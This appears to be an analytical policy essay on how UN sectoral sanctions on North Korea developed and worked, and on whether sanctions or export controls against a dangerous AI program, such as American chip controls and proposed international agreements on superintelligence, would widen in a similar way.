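The Targeted Sanctions Consortium judged separately how well UN sanctions coerce, constrain and signal. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) gives the results for 63 episodes in 23 sanctions regimes since 1991. An episode is a period in which the measures and their main purpose stayed much the same.

| Aim | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
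|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce (change policy) | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constrain (slow the activity or raise its cost) | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signal (express disapproval) | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Coercion succeeded in only five episodes. In the seven episodes meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, all of them in Iran or North Korea, sanctions were not effective for any of the three aims.

These rates are only a rough guide to the sectoral sanctions on North Korea, because the data end before March 2016. The sample does include some bans on a whole line of trade, such as the ban on Sierra Leone's diamonds, which helped bring about a ceasefire in 2000. But that ban took money from a rebel group with few other sources of income, whereas North Korea's government could draw on a whole economy. Biersteker and Hudáková rank sanctions by how much of the population they affect, and put those on oil and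 finance just below comprehensive ones. Few cases in the sample resemble the measures of 2016 and 2017, which the National Committee on North Korea, an American organization, calls "near-comprehensive".

The later sanctions were harsher, but that alone does not justify adjusting the success rates upward. Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016), in *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions*, describe a widespread assumption that more economic pain brings more political gain. Older studies that include comprehensive and unilateral sanctions put the success rate at about a third, which is higher but still means that most fail.

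North Korea had several features that make coercion unlikely to succeed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions work best when the demand is narrow, and that targets will bear very high costs if they think their survival is at stake. The Council demanded that an authoritarian government give up the weapons it relied on for its survival. But sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between sender and target exceeds a tenth of the target's national income, and North Korea's trade with China was probably above that level before 2016. Sanctions that China enforced therefore had a better chance than American ones.

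### Why the tests stopped

After the launch of 28 November 2017, North Korea did not test another nuclear device or ICBM for more than four years. The pause began just as the sanctions reached their height, but the timing alone does not show that the sanctions caused it.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. Recorded exports fell by about $2.6 billion between 2016 and 2018, but more than half of the drop came in 2018, after the tests had stopped. When they stopped, the Council had not yet adopted resolution 2397. Kim Jong Un could still expect exports to fall further, since the bans on coal, seafood and textiles were already in force. In April 2018 he announced that the ruling party would concentrate on the economy. In September his foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told the UN that this "historic task" required a peaceful environment (UN News, 2018).

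North Korea said it stopped testing because its nuclear force was complete. It declared this within hours of the November launch. In his New Year speech, Kim called for the mass production of warheads and missiles, and in April he said that further nuclear and long-range tests were unnecessary. This explanation fits the start of the pause better than economic pressure does. It is less convincing technically, because North Korea had flown its newest ICBM only once, on a steep path that did not test how a warhead would survive a normal flight. When it resumed ICBM tests in 2022, it evidently still had something to learn from them. The declaration may have been partly a way to stop testing without appearing to give in.

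South Korea invited the North to the Winter Olympics of February 2018 and, with the United States, postponed military exercises until after the Games. Kim met South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, in April and Donald Trump in Singapore in June. These meetings came too late to explain why the tests stopped in December, but they gave Kim a reason not to resume them. At Hanoi he promised Trump that the pause would continue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit*.

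The best explanation for why the pause began is probably that North Korea had declared its deterrent complete, and the best explanation for why it lasted through 2018 is probably diplomacy. Economic pressure may have influenced both, and its effect is clearest in what North Korea asked for once talks began. The pause applied only to tests. North Korea would not agree to freeze its weapons programs, and its nuclear plants could keep producing material for warheads.

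### The offer at Hanoi

Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. They canceled a lunch and a signing ceremony and left without an agreement. Trump told reporters that North Korea had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety", according to the White House transcript. Ri called a press conference that night to contradict him.

Ri said that North Korea had asked for relief only from the parts of five UN resolutions that "hamper the economy and the livelihood of our people" (CNN, *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions at summit*, 2019). In return, it would permanently dismantle the plutonium and enriched uranium plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, with American experts present. It was also ready to promise in writing to end nuclear and ICBM tests permanently (Courthouse News).

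Ri's description matches the five resolutions of 2016 and 2017 that contained all the sectoral sanctions.

A senior American official then clarified Trump's statement in the State Department's *Special Briefing* (2019). He said that North Korea had asked for an end to the UN sanctions imposed since March 2016, except those on weapons. American negotiators had gone through the list with their counterparts in the week before the summit. The list included metals, raw materials, transport, seafood, coal and oil, and the official put the value of the relief at "many, many billions of dollars".

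Ri described the request more accurately than Trump did, since North Korea had not asked for relief from the arms embargo, the older UN measures or the separate American sanctions. Trump was closer to the truth about the request's economic effect, because almost all the UN's pressure on North Korea's trade came from the measures that Ri wanted removed. If exports had returned to their 2016 level, North Korea would have earned about $2.6 billion more a year, before subtracting the cost of materials such as cloth. American sanctions would still have deterred some banks and companies.

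The two sides also disagreed about the size of North Korea's offer. Vice Foreign Minister Choe Son Hui said it covered the whole of Yongbyon, according to the Korea Policy Institute's *North Korean Vice Foreign Minister Choe Son Hui on the Hanoi Summit* (2019). The American official said it covered only part of a site with more than 300 facilities, and that North Korea's negotiators had struggled to define which part. American intelligence believed there were also enrichment plants elsewhere. Closing Yongbyon would have reduced North Korea's ability to make more weapons, perhaps substantially, but would not have ended it. It would not have removed the warheads North Korea already had.

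North Korea's negotiators could have put American sanctions, a peace treaty or recognition first, but they asked instead for relief from the sanctions on coal, textiles, seafood and oil. That choice is hard to explain if the sectoral sanctions had done little damage. In return, however, North Korea offered to give up only a production site and keep its weapons. Trump asked for more, and Kim went home without a deal. The sanctions were painful enough to make North Korea offer something, but not enough to make it offer what the United States would accept.

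### Why there was no partial deal

An obvious compromise would have been to trade part of the sanctions relief for part of the program. In December 2018, North Korea had proposed resolving issues "one by one", in a statement quoted in The Guardian's *North Korea warns US sanctions could derail plans to denuclearise* (2018). According to the Congressional Research Service, the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, had also suggested before the Hanoi summit that sanctions relief could come in stages.

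After the summit the American position hardened, or at least became clearer. On the day the summit ended, an official told reporters that the American approach was "not all or nothing". A week later, a senior official said that nobody in the administration favored going step by step (State Department, 2019). In his view, that approach had already failed in the 1994 Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium production for several years, and in the Six-Party Talks. On 11 March Biegun said that the United States would not "do denuclearization incrementally" (AFP's *US opposes incremental denuclearization of N. Korea*, 2019). The Arms Control Association's *An Uncertain Future for North Korean Talks* describes this policy as offering North Korea no sanctions relief until it had disarmed completely.

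The United States had a serious reason for refusing. North Korea would not freeze its weapons programs, so the official argued that sanctions relief would in effect subsidize them. This applies the earlier argument about revenue to lifting the sanctions, and it still sets no limit. If it rules out even a little relief, the only possible deal requires North Korea to disarm first and trust the United States to keep its promise afterward.

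The official also said that the sanctions were "layered on top of each other" and "not severable". That may have been true politically, but the Council could legally have changed them separately, since coal, textiles, seafood and oil each had their own paragraphs. For example, it could have restored the old coal cap in exchange for the closure of one plant at Yongbyon. In exchange for a further step, it could have raised the cap or suspended the textile ban for a year.

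Nobody had prepared such a schedule, and the Council had never set the benchmarks for relief that Venezuela requested in 2016. The Council eased none of the sectoral bans through 2018, while the tests were suspended. Ri complained that September that it had even rejected proposals for a statement welcoming the Singapore summit. Nikki Haley answered, in PTV News' *US Remains Committed to N. Korea Sanctions*, that the resolutions dealt with a threat that was "still there".

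Biersteker and Hudáková explain that broad sanctions often have this problem. A sender can tighten or relax targeted measures in response to what the target does, but comprehensive sanctions are harder to ease gradually because any easing looks like a loss of resolve. By 2019 the sanctions on North Korea had much the same problem, although the Council had built them up one industry at a time. *(D)evolution of UN Sanctions on North Korea* (2022) likewise argues that the sanctions became rigid while the United States kept its freedom to engage with North Korea or contain it.

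Partial relief also carried a risk for the United States. If North Korea took the money and broke its promises, the Council would need a new resolution to restore the bans, and China or Russia could veto it. The Council had solved this problem for Iran in 2015. Under resolution 2231, the old sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore bring them back, and Britain and France, together with Germany, did so in 2025. South Korean media later reported Choe as saying that Trump had been open to a similar clause at Hanoi but that his advisers had opposed it. Her account is difficult to check, and it fits North Korea's habit of praising Trump and blaming his staff.

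A schedule would not have guaranteed a deal. The two sides had not agreed on what "denuclearization" meant, and North Korea had not declared its other nuclear sites. American law set further conditions for relief, including improvements in prison camps and the return of people North Korea had abducted, so North Korea could have given up its weapons and still faced some American sanctions.

### From Hanoi to the vetoes

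Kim did not end the talks immediately. In a speech in April 2019, he gave the United States until the end of the year to change its approach (reproduced in Katzeff Silberstein, 2019, *Kim Jong-un's speech at the SPA in April 2019*). In May, North Korea resumed short-range missile tests, which Trump played down. A last round of talks in Stockholm failed in October.

The draft that China and Russia proposed that December would have lifted the bans on seafood, textiles and workers abroad, and exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas. The two Koreas had agreed in 2018 to modernize the North's railways, but South Korea could do little of the work under the sanctions. Less than a week before the deadline for sending North Korean workers home, the United States called the proposal "premature", NK News reported. A revised draft that China and Russia proposed in 2021 would also have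 lifted the limit on refined oil. They never put either draft to a vote.

China and Russia presented the relief mainly as help for civilians and did not ask North Korea to close anything in return. The United States offered no sanctions relief before complete disarmament. The Council therefore never voted on the kind of exchange Biegun had hinted at before Hanoi, in which North Korea would receive a particular concession for each step it took.

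At the end of 2019, with his deadline about to pass, Kim said he no longer felt bound by the pause in tests. He waited more than two years before launching another ICBM, and the border closure during the pandemic may have been one reason. North Korea was testing missiles at a record rate by May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed more sanctions in the Council.

### The end of the Panel and the start of the MSMT

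Russia's next veto ended the work of the Panel of Experts, the UN's own investigators. By March 2024, the Panel was examining evidence that North Korea was supplying Russia with arms for its war in Ukraine. South Korea, Ukraine and the United States accused Russia of trying to prevent scrutiny of this trade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Sanctions*. Russia said that the sanctions were out of date and that the Council should set an end date for them. Both explanations could be true, but Russia had voted to renew the Panel every year until the Panel began to investigate Russia itself.

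The MSMT took over the task in October 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It can publish without Chinese or Russian consent, which has made it more direct than the Panel. But the Panel included experts from China and Russia, so its findings were harder for those governments to dismiss. Unlike the Panel, the MSMT also cannot ask the 1718 Committee to act.

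The change also weakened the sanctions as a signal. After the vote on resolution 2397, Kazakhstan's ambassador hoped that the Council was sending North Korea "a very clear message", according to the United Nations. The vote was unanimous, but one permanent member has since bought North Korean arms in violation of rules it voted for, and has stopped the UN from investigating. Other governments considering building nuclear weapons can still see that North Korea suffered heavily, but also that it eventually found a powerful partner willing to ignore the rules.

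### Income from theft and arms sales

The revenue argument holds only if the government cannot replace its lost export income. Since 2017 North Korea has found two large new sources of income.

The first is stealing cryptocurrency, digital money that its owner can transfer without a bank. In its last full report, the Panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. That averages roughly $430 million a year, or about a sixth of the export income lost by 2018. In October 2025, the MSMT estimated that the thefts had grown to about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 amount came from one attack in February on the exchange Bybit, which the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

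In a good year for the hackers, theft may replace more than half of the lost export revenue. The stolen currency is worth less to North Korea than its face value, because the country has to disguise its origin, pay intermediaries and find someone who will exchange it for cash or goods, and because exchanges and police freeze some of it. But stealing it requires no imported materials.

Hackers linked to North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, a month before resolution 2270, so the sectoral sanctions did not start the thefts. But closing legal trade made theft more attractive by comparison. Increased corruption and crime was the most common unintended effect in the UN sanctions episodes that Biersteker and Hudáková examined, occurring in 69 percent of them.

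Arms sales to Russia are probably larger. According to the MSMT's first report, published in May 2025, Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024. North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles that year. The prices are secret, but Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in October 2024 that the arms deals were worth up to $5.5 billion, about twice the yearly loss of exports. This upper estimate is based on the value of the weapons and doesn't establish what Russia paid.

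Much of the payment appears to be in goods. Jones reports in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery* that Russia has supplied weapons technology, food, oil and tourists in exchange for arms and troops. For the weapons program, this may be better than cash, because Russia can provide equipment and advice that North Korea could not buy elsewhere.

These deals break the ban on arms exports, one of the oldest and most targeted parts of the sanctions. By 2025, the sectoral bans were keeping legal exports very low while the government earned far more from weapons. The mix of income had shifted from mining and garment work toward hacking and arms production, whose earnings the government controls more closely. This is close to the opposite of what the revenue argument implied would happen.

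### The arsenal since 2017

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads in January 2018. Its January 2025 estimate was about 50, with enough nuclear material for up to 40 more. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because SIPRI has changed how it counts material that North Korea has not yet made into warheads. In January 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said that the North was producing enough material each year for 10 to 20 weapons.

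On this evidence, the sanctions failed to coerce North Korea. It is less certain whether they constrained its weapons program. They made foreign parts more expensive and forced buyers to work through front companies, which probably delayed some projects. But North Korea mines its own uranium and had already built most of the plants it needed. Wan Mahadi, Tan and Govindasamy, in *Enforcement Gaps and Sanctions Resilience*, also attribute its ability to adapt partly to its long economic isolation. The sanctions may have slowed the program modestly, but this is unproven because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many weapons North Korea would have built without them.

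Kim now presents the arsenal as permanent. In September 2025 he announced that North Korea would develop its nuclear and conventional forces together. In March 2026 he told parliament that prioritizing security while developing the economy had been "very correct".

The exchanges of autumn 2026 suggest that neither side expects the other to change its position. On 21 September, responding to the MSMT's report on overseas workers, North Korea's Foreign Ministry said that no new sanctions would block the country's development (Reuters). In late October the eleven MSMT states and the European Union issued a joint statement calling for continued enforcement. They also welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyberattacks and workers abroad.

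North Korea replied on 31 October that the sanctions were "doomed to go bankrupt" and that Western governments could not prove the sanctions worked, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). It also objected that these governments were denying its "constitutional status" as a nuclear power. Seven years earlier, at Hanoi, its negotiators were still willing to discuss what closing Yongbyon was worth.

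## Whether sanctions over a dangerous AI program would widen in the same way

The UN has never imposed sanctions over an AI program. The Security Council could use the Chapter VII powers it used against North Korea if it first determined that the program was a threat to the peace. Resolution 2397 already restricts AI in North Korea as a side effect, because it bans the sale to North Korea of goods under HS codes 84 and 85, which include computers and computer chips as well as water pumps and solar panels.

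There is no direct evidence of how sanctions aimed at AI itself would develop. The best indirect evidence comes from researchers' proposals and American export controls on AI chips.

### Proposals for sanctions over AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, published one of the most detailed plans, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until this can be done safely.

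The coalition would ban training any AI model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor training that uses more than 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

The coalition would first restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. If that failed, it would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and finally to other ways of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues think the measures must reach every country because ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In their summary of the agreement, they list economic sanctions as a standard tool but do not specify which trade the sanctions would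 cover.

An earlier draft treaty appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article XII, trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come before "protective actions", which are a last resort. The article includes both targeted sanctions and potentially very broad ones, and does not rank them.

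*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* comes closest to the North Korean pattern, by design. It argues that countries other than the superpowers cannot win a race to ASI and have little control over its risks, so they should form a coalition. Penalties would rise from stronger export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation as a state pursued more dangerous research. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.

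Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the superpowers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give one state dominance or escape its control. They think such sabotage would be relatively easy, through cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centers. For terrorists and "small pariah states", they recommend nonproliferation, which includes tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers. States that can disable a data center have less reason to restrict ordinary trade, because they do not have to wait for sanctions to weaken an economy.

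None of these plans is government policy, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, first restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

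The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization, explains the reasoning in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its military access to the best commercial AI, so controls aimed only at the military could not work well. This resembles the revenue argument, because both justify restricting civilian activity that can contribute to a weapons program. But it justifies restrictions only on technology that the military could use, whereas the revenue argument also covers exports such as coal and clothing.

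| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | First broad controls |
| October 2023 | Additional controls on the same kinds of goods | Wider |
| December 2024 | 140 more names on the list of restricted buyers | Wider |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing for chips, and controls on some AI models | Abandoned in May 2025 |
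| September 2025 | Restrictions on listed companies extended to their affiliates | Suspended since November 2025 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | Narrower |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licenses for five more countries | Wider |

Evasion drove much of the widening, as it did with North Korea. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Chinese developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Manufacturers could also understate how fast their chips exchanged data, or sell chips with adjustable speeds. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the 140 buyers added in December 2024 included companies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore that might pass goods on.

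Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this the "path of least resistance" around the controls. BIS gave this workaround as the reason for its latest rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100 chips at 15,840 units each.

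Exporters also need licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The new licensing rule exempts qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries.

The controls have therefore spread from items to companies and then to third countries, but not to ordinary trade. A Chinese clothing factory can still export to the United States without violating them.

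The government has also dropped or suspended some of its broadest measures. BIS planned a worldwide licensing system in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) but abandoned it after industry and American allies protested. In January 2026 it eased its policy on exporting some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The terms, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

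The rule on affiliates became part of a trade truce. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended the suspension of several of its measures at the same time, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. China has also suspended a ban on selling goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

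The Security Council never eased a sectoral ban on North Korea in this way. China could retaliate against the United States, but North Korea had almost nothing to withhold. Any permanent member can also block the lifting of a UN sanction, whereas BIS can change an export control without advance notice, so UN sanctions over AI would be harder to reverse than American ones.

### Whether narrow controls would be enough

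Five conditions helped to widen the sanctions on North Korea. Narrow controls had failed, any income could fund the program, the tests were public and easy to date, the country's main trading partner agreed to wider sanctions, and the countries imposing them lost little.

Narrow controls have a better chance of working against an AI program than they had against North Korea, which mined its own uranium. Leading AI models require thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to uranium in the nuclear age and note that Taiwan is central to chip production. Most states could not replace the chips if the main suppliers refused to sell.

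But the controls on China have not kept out all restricted chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached the country need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total, enough for a very large data center. China is also building its own chip industry. By September 2023 the Chinese company SMIC had produced a phone processor well beyond the level that American controls were meant to keep China from reaching, although making a good phone chip does not prove that a company can make AI chips in large numbers.

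Export controls also don't affect chips that a country already has, so Scher and colleagues want the coalition to find existing chips as well as track new ones. If a state refused to let inspectors in, its opponents could claim that narrow measures had failed, as they did with North Korea.

The sanctions would probably widen next to parts and supporting equipment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, defines AI hardware to include power supplies, cooling and networking equipment. It also counts as "advanced" any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which covers many chips in ordinary electronics. A sales ban based on these definitions would affect far more than AI. Under the metals ban on North Korea, aid agencies needed an exemption even for screws, and customs officers might similarly require one for a hospital's cooling unit.

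### The revenue argument applied to AI

The revenue argument is weak for AI because computing power is cheap compared with the income of most states. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 760 of them would cost about $24 million. Running at half their top speed, they would complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI plan, in about a month. The MSMT estimates that North Korea's hackers stole roughly 70 times the price of those chips in the first nine months of 2025.

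A more ambitious project would cost much more. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $310 million, not including buildings, power and staff. That is about 11 percent of North Korea's recorded exports in 2016, but a small expense for a country with a mid-sized economy. Broad sanctions would have to make such a country much poorer before it could no longer afford the chips, so refusing to sell it the chips would be far more direct.

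The argument is stronger for the AI industry's own income. A company that sells access to its models can spend the money on training new ones. The middle-power coalition would restrict imports of AI services from non-members, which would cut off some of this income without restricting other trade.

Governments could also justify broad sanctions on grounds other than revenue. The middle-power proposal treats isolation mainly as a way to deter states, and justifies it by the scale of the danger. If a government believes that an AI program could kill everyone, almost any economic measure will seem proportionate. Like the revenue argument, this reasoning sets no limit on what to sanction. It also depends on a judgment about risk that governments may not share, whereas nobody on the Council doubted that North Korea had tested nuclear weapons.

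### Events that could trigger sanctions

A training run produces no event like a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground, or a long-range missile launch, which other states can detect in flight. Because other states could detect North Korea's tests, the Council could agree on what North Korea had done and begin negotiating within days.

A large training run is still hard to hide completely. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see one another's AI projects fairly well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. Chip sales, power consumption and whistleblowers can reveal a data center. It is harder to tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to find out. A government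 that wanted to protect the target could dispute the evidence, as China and Russia did when other states presented satellite images of oil tankers.

Even confirming that a training run took place would not show that the model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues say there is no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. A serious accident or attack would be easier to date, but they want development to stop before one happens.

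The middle-power proposal links countermeasures to specific redlines in advance, so that all members act together. This would be a more detailed version of the trigger clauses in the North Korea resolutions, which seldom named the next measure. The proposal would also be clearer about when penalties end. They are meant to make states accept verification, so a state that joined could presumably expect them to be lifted.

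The treaty draft would make it easier to declare a violation. It presumes that unauthorized AI development above its limits is meant to create superintelligence, so other states would not have to prove intent. Clear rules like this could make sanctions widen faster than they did for North Korea, because members would already have agreed on the next step. Without such an agreement, the lack of a visible test, like North Korea's weapons tests, would more likely slow sanctions down.

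### Trading partners and losses to the senders

China made the sectoral sanctions on North Korea possible by voting for them and, for a time, enforcing them. MIRI's plan depends on the same kind of agreement, because the United States and China would lead the coalition. If the two agreed on a target, they could probably persuade most other states to follow, since they control much of what an AI program needs and few countries could afford to lose trade with both.

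The treaty draft would also make it harder for any one country to block measures. It gives the five permanent Security Council members seats on a 15-member executive council, but most decisions need only a majority and no member has a veto. Russia could not have blocked such a body in May 2022 the way it blocked the Security Council. However, unlike a Chapter VII decision, a treaty binds only the states that join it.

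Without an agreement, Washington and Beijing would probably each use their own controls. SIPRI warns that unilateral and coercive export controls threaten the multilateral arrangements that states use to keep dangerous goods from spreading. So American chip controls may make it harder to win Chinese support for joint measures later, even if they slow Chinese AI now.

The senders would also have more to lose. The United States had almost no trade with North Korea, but its companies earn large sums from selling chips and computing power abroad, including to its allies. Protests from these companies and allies helped end the worldwide licensing plan within months. China's controls on gallium and other minerals gave American manufacturers a further reason to want a truce.

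The middle-power proposal tries to reduce this problem by spreading the harm from retaliation across the coalition. That would be difficult, because a superpower could threaten or reward members one at a time. The countries most dependent on its technology would have the strongest reasons to leave.

These losses make it harder to widen sanctions against a large economy. They would do little to protect a small one.

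### Three possible targets

A small state that hosts data centers would be the easiest target. It has no veto and probably makes no AI chips, and most states imposing sanctions would lose little by cutting off its trade. In this respect it resembles North Korea in 2016. But narrow measures would also be most likely to work against such a state. If a foreign company owned the data center, the company's home government could order the company to stop. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter states that refused to join an agreement.

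Broad sanctions would become more likely if the small state already had enough chips and its government protected the project. They would still be a poor way to stop the project, which could continue on imported computers and a modest amount of electricity while the rest of the economy suffered. Other states might impose them anyway, because a trade ban would do them little harm and be less dangerous than an attack.

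Whether sanctions would widen is harder to predict for a mid-sized economy, which might have its own engineers, several trading partners and allies who could protect it. Iran, with its many oil customers, is a closer comparison than North Korea. A permanent member of the UN Security Council might also veto measures against a friendly government.

A middle power with a dangerous AI program would still depend on foreign technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry, and that relying on American or Chinese AI exposes them to decisions made elsewhere. Countries imposing sanctions could restrict chips, cloud services and AI models before clothing or food. These restrictions could affect many businesses without a ban on ordinary goods. Sanctions would probably widen within technology and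 finance first, and go further only if the target's main partners agreed.

The third possible target is a permanent member of the Security Council. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, which is second. Both have a veto. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party, but not from votes on Chapter VII sanctions. The Council therefore cannot sanction the states with the most advanced AI programs.

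Other states could act outside the UN, as the United States has done with its chip export controls. Experience so far suggests that these measures would widen unevenly and that the two sides would trade some of them away. Finke expects that the main reason for great powers to comply with an agreement would be to protect their reputations, unless states could switch off one another's AI infrastructure. The middle-power coalition would try to apply stronger pressure, but its supporters concede that even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed ASI was within reach.

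### The pace of sanctions and the pace of AI

The Council took almost 22 months to get from resolution 2270 to resolution 2397. North Korea's weapons program advanced during that time, but warheads and missiles needed much the same materials throughout, whereas an AI program's needs change much faster.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. The table applies this rate to three intervals from the North Korean case.

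| Interval | Length | Operations still needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth nuclear test to resolution 2321 | 82 days | 78% |
| Resolution 2270 to resolution 2397 | 660 days | 14% |
| Resolution 2270 to the Hanoi summit | Almost 3 years | 4% |

For example, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After 660 days of progress in training methods at this rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under seven months. The MIRI plan would let a private owner keep that many chips without monitoring, which is one reason it also restricts research into better training methods.

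The trend is an average and may not continue. Some advances come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about as much as the average trend would achieve between the two resolutions. AI systems that help with AI research could also speed up progress.

Building a data center does not take long either. According to Finke, developers have completed one frontier facility in around four months, and the shortest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. At the four-month pace, a state could build several facilities in succession in the time the Council took to move from its first sectoral measure over North Korea to its last.

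A limit on computing power would therefore need frequent revision. The Council's limit on refined oil for North Korea has stayed at 500,000 barrels a year since 2018. The treaty draft would let the head of its proposed agency lower the training limits immediately in an emergency, subject to approval by the executive council within 30 days.

The Security Council can adopt sanctions quickly. It adopted two of its North Korea resolutions eight days after a test each, and governments could agree on AI measures before they needed them. But broad sanctions take time to affect an economy, and longer to change a government's policy. More than half the fall in North Korea's exports between 2016 and 2018 came in the second year, and the government did not offer to close Yongbyon until September 2018.

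This delay could lead senders to widen sanctions much faster, perhaps by starting with an embargo. That would have some advantages, since sanctions work best when the target does not expect them. But senders would lose the chance to see whether a narrower measure would have been enough.

Senders might also give up on sanctions as too slow. According to the middle-power proposal, economic pressure may be enough only if the agreement starts early, and states may need more extreme measures later. The treaty draft requires trying sanctions and other peaceful steps first, except in emergencies or "time-sensitive situations". If governments believed a program was only months from success, they might go directly from chip controls to sabotage or an attack.

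## What pressure on a whole economy over AI would cost

Governments that feared a dangerous AI program might prefer broad sanctions to an attack, since a war would probably do far more harm. The sanctions could still do great economic damage. Sanctions on a small country would hurt its own people almost exclusively, whereas sanctions on China or the United States would affect most of the world.

### Who pays

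The target loses income because it can no longer export what it makes well or import what others make better. The countries imposing the sanctions lose the same trade, though it is usually a smaller share of their income, and they lose more if the target retaliates. Third countries may lose customers and suppliers, or they may gain business by reselling goods that the target cannot buy directly.

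Losses to civilians overlap with losses to the target, because most of a country's income goes to its people. But a national average does not show how a government divides the loss. The government can protect its weapons program and leave the rest of the country with less, as happened in North Korea. Income figures also don't measure harms such as delayed surgery.

### The standard trade formula

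Economists often estimate what a country would lose if all its trade ended with a short formula:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

Here λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, and θ measures how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. If foreign goods become 1 percent more expensive relative to domestic goods, spending on them falls by about θ percent relative to spending on domestic goods. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare showed in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* that the formula holds in several widely used models of trade.

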